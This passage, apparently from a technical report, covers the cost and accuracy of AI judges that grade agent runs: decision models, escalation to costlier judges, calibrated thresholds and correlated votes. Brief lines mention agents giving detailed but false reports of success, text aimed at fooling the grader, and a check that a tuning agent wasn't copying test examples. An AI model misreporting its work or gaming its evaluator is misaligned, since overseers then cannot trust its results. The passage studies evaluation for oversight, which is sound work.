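Suppose one judge costs 1 cent a run and is wrong on 10% of runs, while another costs 10 cents a run and is wrong on 5%. If each error costs $1, the expected total is 11 cents a run for the first judge and 15 cents for the second. If each error costs $5, the totals are 51 and 35 cents. The second judge is cheaper overall when an error costs more than $1.80. False passes and false failures rarely cost the same, so a real calculation needs a separate term for each.

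Developers also need more labels to correct the results of a weak judge. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of tasks, and its developers want to estimate that rate to within 5 points using PPI++ and verdicts on 2,000 further runs. With the earlier example judge, whose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity 0.70, they need about 236 labelled runs. With a judge that scores 0.90 on both, they need about 142. At $8 a label, the better judge costs less overall, even at 35 cents a verdict compared with 1 cent for the weaker one.

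### Decision models

Most model judges write their verdicts as text, and many write long reasoning first. A decision model instead reads the material and a question with fixed answers, such as "pass" and "fail", and returns a probability for each answer in one step. It writes no text, and some providers charge only for the text it reads. However, it gives no reasons for a person to check.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and typically answered in 0.15 seconds. GPT-6 Astra, set to reason briefly, cost $12.18 for the same number and typically took 1.89 seconds. Both matched 92.5% of the labels on RewardBench, but on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, Jev scored 78.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1%.

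Jev did about as well as GPT-6 when the answer was visible in the text, such as whether a reply refused a harmful request. It did much worse when it had to work the answer out, scoring 68.4% on logic puzzles against GPT-6's 95.9%. This suggests that, when evaluating agents, a decision model could compare a submitted date with the requested one but would do poorly at judging whether a code patch works.

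In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) compared 14 decision models, including a newer version of Jev, with four judges that generate text. The decision models' accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 66.6% to 84.6%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Five of them were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on all five sets of comparisons where Subramanian tested both.

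Giving the decision models a reference answer largely closed their gap with reasoning judges. GPT-5.6 solved each problem once, and the decision models checked only whether an answer agreed with that solution. With this help, 11 of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

The savings are largest when many answers share one reference. Subramanian gave the judges 16 answers to each of 180 questions with a single correct answer and recorded how often the answer they ranked first was correct.

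| Judge | First-ranked answer correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.7% | $0.0027 |
| Jev with a shared reference | 90.8% | $0.0051 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 91.2% | $0.0827 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.6% | $0.1308 |

Jev with a reference cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, although Subramanian had to assume which of GPT-5.6's prices applied. The saving nearly disappears when each reference is used for only one comparison. On JudgeBench, a small decision model called Kev-4B cost $4.47 per 1,000 judgments with references, and almost all of that was spent on writing the references. GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost $6.76 and was more accurate.

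A benchmark that gives the same task to many agents could share references in this way, but most requests to a live service differ from one another. References also require a task with one checkable answer. On instruction-following problems that allow many good answers, Kev-4B's accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist. A wrong reference can also mislead the judge on every answer judged against it.

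### A decision model on agent runs

Subramanian also tested the models on 292 web-agent runs from AGENTREWARDBENCH. The judges received the goal, the agent's steps and shortened reasoning, and a text version of the final page, but no screenshots. When Kev-4B passed every run it rated at least 50% likely to have succeeded, it found 88.0% of the successful runs, more than any of the four text-generating judges. Its precision was 65.3%, so about a third of the runs it passed had failed. GPT-5.6 with reasoning found 65.2% of the successful runs, with a precision of 81.1%.

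A stricter threshold doesn't make the small model perform as well as the large one. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6, its sensitivity fell to 29.3%. Larger decision models did better. At the 50% threshold, Perplexity AI's pplx-decider had 77.4% precision and 70.7% sensitivity.

Whether Kev-4B is good enough depends on what developers do with its verdicts. The published figures imply that it passed 43 of the 200 failed runs, while GPT-5.6 passed 14, so anyone using Kev-4B to select training runs would get too many failures. But the figures also imply a correlation of about 0.62 between verdicts and labels for both models, so their verdicts would be about equally useful for estimating a success rate with the help of human labels.

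None of the judges was good at finding side effects, and Kev-4B never gave a side effect a probability above 42.5%. Models also differ in how well they resist text addressed to the grader.

### Escalating the doubtful cases

Instead of choosing between a cheap judge and a costly one, developers can use both. The cheap judge scores every run, and if its confidence is below a threshold, the costly judge decides instead. The average price is

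$$C = c_{\text{cheap}} + e \cdot c_{\text{dear}}$$

where $e$ is the share of runs escalated. If the two judges charge 1 cent and 20 cents and the cheap one escalates 20% of runs, a verdict costs 5 cents on average. If the cheap judge costs half as much as the other, it has to settle more than half of the runs itself to save anything.

People can be the last stage, but even a few human reviews make up most of the cost. If a tenth of the costly judge's cases go to people at $8 each, people review only 2% of all runs but add 16 cents to the average cost per run.

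Subramanian chose each threshold on 30% of the items and tested it on the rest. On LLMBar, pplx-decider escalated 17% of the pairs to Claude Opus 5.5. Together they were 91.7% accurate, the same as Opus alone, at 21% of its cost. But pplx-decider alone was 90.0% accurate, so escalation added a net of only about five correct answers on roughly 290 pairs.

The saving was smaller on JudgeBench, a harder test. The same two models reached 91.5% accuracy by escalating 41% of the pairs, at 43% of the cost of using Opus alone, which scored 94.4%. The method failed on RewardBench 2, where judges choose the best of four answers. The threshold chosen for Jev led to no escalations, so accuracy stayed at 82.0%, whereas Opus would have reached 90.5%.

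### Choosing a safe threshold

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a way to escalate while guaranteeing a chosen level of agreement with people.

1. Collect a calibration set with human labels, and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each item.
2. Start with the strictest threshold. Count how often the judge disagrees with people on the items it would accept, and calculate an upper confidence limit for that rate.
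3. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the upper limit exceeds the tolerated rate of disagreement.
4. Do the same for each stronger judge. If even the last judge isn't confident enough, give no verdict.

Suppose developers want 90% agreement between the judge and people, with at most a 10% risk that the threshold misses this target. If the judge would accept 100 calibration items at that threshold, it can disagree with people on at most five of them. Six would be too many because, in a sample this small, an observed disagreement rate of 6% is too close to the 10% disagreement allowed.

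Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries with 500 calibration items and a target of 90%. The method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the summaries, and the two cheaper models supplied more than half of those verdicts. The guarantee applies to accepted items on average, and only if new items resemble the calibration set, so it would no longer hold for the restaurant agent once deposit requests became common.

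Models' confidence scores are often too high, so Jung and colleagues instead measured confidence by simulating several annotators. They showed the judge examples of each annotator's past choices, had it judge the item as each of them would, and used the level of agreement as the confidence score. This works better but needs several calls for each item, which reduces the saving.

Li and colleagues set a different goal, which was to lose no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with using GPT-6 alone. For each labelled item, let $d$ be 1 if only the combination is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. They chose the most permissive threshold for which

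$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

where $\bar{d}$ and $s_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of $d$ over $n$ items. In one case, a threshold of 0.90 lost exactly two points on 100 items. The left side was −0.043, so they moved to 0.95. The margin for error matters a great deal. In simulations with about 100 labels, thresholds chosen without it lost more than two points nearly half the time, compared with about 5% of the time with it.

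They then ran the procedure live on 570 pairs from two new sets where Jev was weak. It escalated 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, matched GPT-6's accuracy and cut the cost from $16.60 to $12.50 per 1,000 pairs. The thresholds relied on 200 labelled pairs, which the benchmarks supplied free. If each label had cost $8, the developers would have had to judge about 390,000 more pairs to recover the labelling cost. Escalation recovers that cost sooner when the cheap judge can settle most cases, or when each verdict from the expensive judge costs more, as it may for long agent runs.

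Escalation can't correct an error that both judges make. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 also made 15 of Jev's 75 errors. Escalation also doesn't help when the cheap judge is confidently wrong, and Li and colleagues found that Jev's confidence was a poorer guide when the worse answer was more elaborate. An agent's detailed but false report of a successful booking might have the same effect. None of these three studies tested escalation on agent runs.

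### Why more votes from one judge buy little

Developers sometimes call the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. The votes usually share the same mistakes, so this improves accuracy less than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, the majority verdict of five votes from a judge that is right 80% of the time would be right 94% of the time.

Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge's errors on repeated calls. On LLMBar, it was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for the MiniMax models. They also used a formula that allows for this. Let $p$ be the accuracy of one vote and $\rho$ the correlation. The chance that a vote is right varies from item to item, following a beta distribution with

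$$\alpha = p\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - 1\right), \qquad \beta = (1-p)\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - 1\right)$$

With $p = 0.80$ and $\rho = 0.7$, five votes combined are right 80.7% of the time, so the developer pays five times as much for less than one percentage point of extra accuracy. The formula's predictions were typically within one point of the accuracy Yang and colleagues observed, while predictions that assumed the votes were independent were off by 8 or 9 points.

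The smallest Qwen3 gained only about two points from five votes, but this result is weaker evidence than it looks. The model was wrong more often than right, so a majority verdict would have been less accurate than a single vote even if the votes had been independent.

Mixing different models didn't restore independence either. Results on agent runs are similar. Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods that all used GPT-5-mini. The precision and sensitivity they report for three votes out of six imply an accuracy of about 91.0%, compared with 90.8% for the simple method alone. Three of the six methods together use about 44,000 tokens per run, while the simple one uses 3,500.

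### Letting an agent design the evaluator

Building an evaluator can take weeks of an expert's time. Over three weeks, one researcher developed the Universal Verifier, which contains about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes an attempt to automate this work with Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's coding tool.

The researchers kept the code but deleted all the instructions, and gave the agent their general design principles. The agent wrote new instructions, tested them on the 140 labelled runs and tried again. Each change had to raise kappa without raising the false positive rate, or the system reversed it. A second agent checked that the first wasn't copying test examples into the instructions.

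The agent took about a day, or 5% of the expert's time, and the researchers say it reached about 70% of the expert's quality. The kappas they report, about 0.55 for the agent and 0.70 for the expert, give a ratio nearer 79%. Most of the agent's changes were small, and it missed some of the structural decisions that had helped the expert most. When the agent started from the expert's finished version, it improved that version further.

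This suggests using people for the overall design and an agent for the tuning, but it doesn't show that an agent could build the evaluator alone. The agent started with the expert's code and principles and needed the 140 expert labels. It also tuned and measured its work on the same runs, so its score would probably be lower on new ones.

### When a new judge pays for itself

Suppose a company pays 20 cents a verdict and finds a judge that charges 2 cents. Before switching, it spends $6,000 on new human labels to validate the judge and $1,000 on rescoring old runs so that results stay comparable. The number of verdicts needed to recover the money is

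$$N = \frac{\text{cost of switching}}{\text{saving per verdict} - \text{increase in error rate} \times \text{cost of an error}}$$

If the new judge makes no more errors than the old one, the switch pays for itself after $7,000 / $0.18, or about 39,000 verdicts. A service that scores 500 runs a day would reach that number in 11 weeks. A research team that scores 5,000 runs a year would need almost eight years, and would probably have replaced the judge again by then.

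A small increase in errors can erase the saving from switching judges. If each error costs $10, a rise of one percentage point in the error rate cuts the saving to 8 cents per verdict, and the company needs 87,500 verdicts to break even. If the rise is 1.8 points or more, the company never breaks even. A validation sample of a few hundred runs can't reliably detect such a small rise, so a company with expensive errors should switch only for a large saving. Monitoring also costs more if the new judge needs more frequent checks against anchors.

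Falling prices make it attractive to replace an evaluator once, but less attractive to replace it again. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of a given level of performance may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites an estimate, based on the cost of getting a correct answer, of about a 24-fold fall a year on one mathematics test and a threefold fall on another. None of these figures comes from judging agent runs.

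If prices for judging fell tenfold in the next year, a judge as good as the company's 2-cent one would cost 0.2 cents, so switching again would save only 1.8 cents a verdict. If validation and rescoring still cost $7,000, the company would need about 390,000 verdicts to recover that, ten times as many as the first time.
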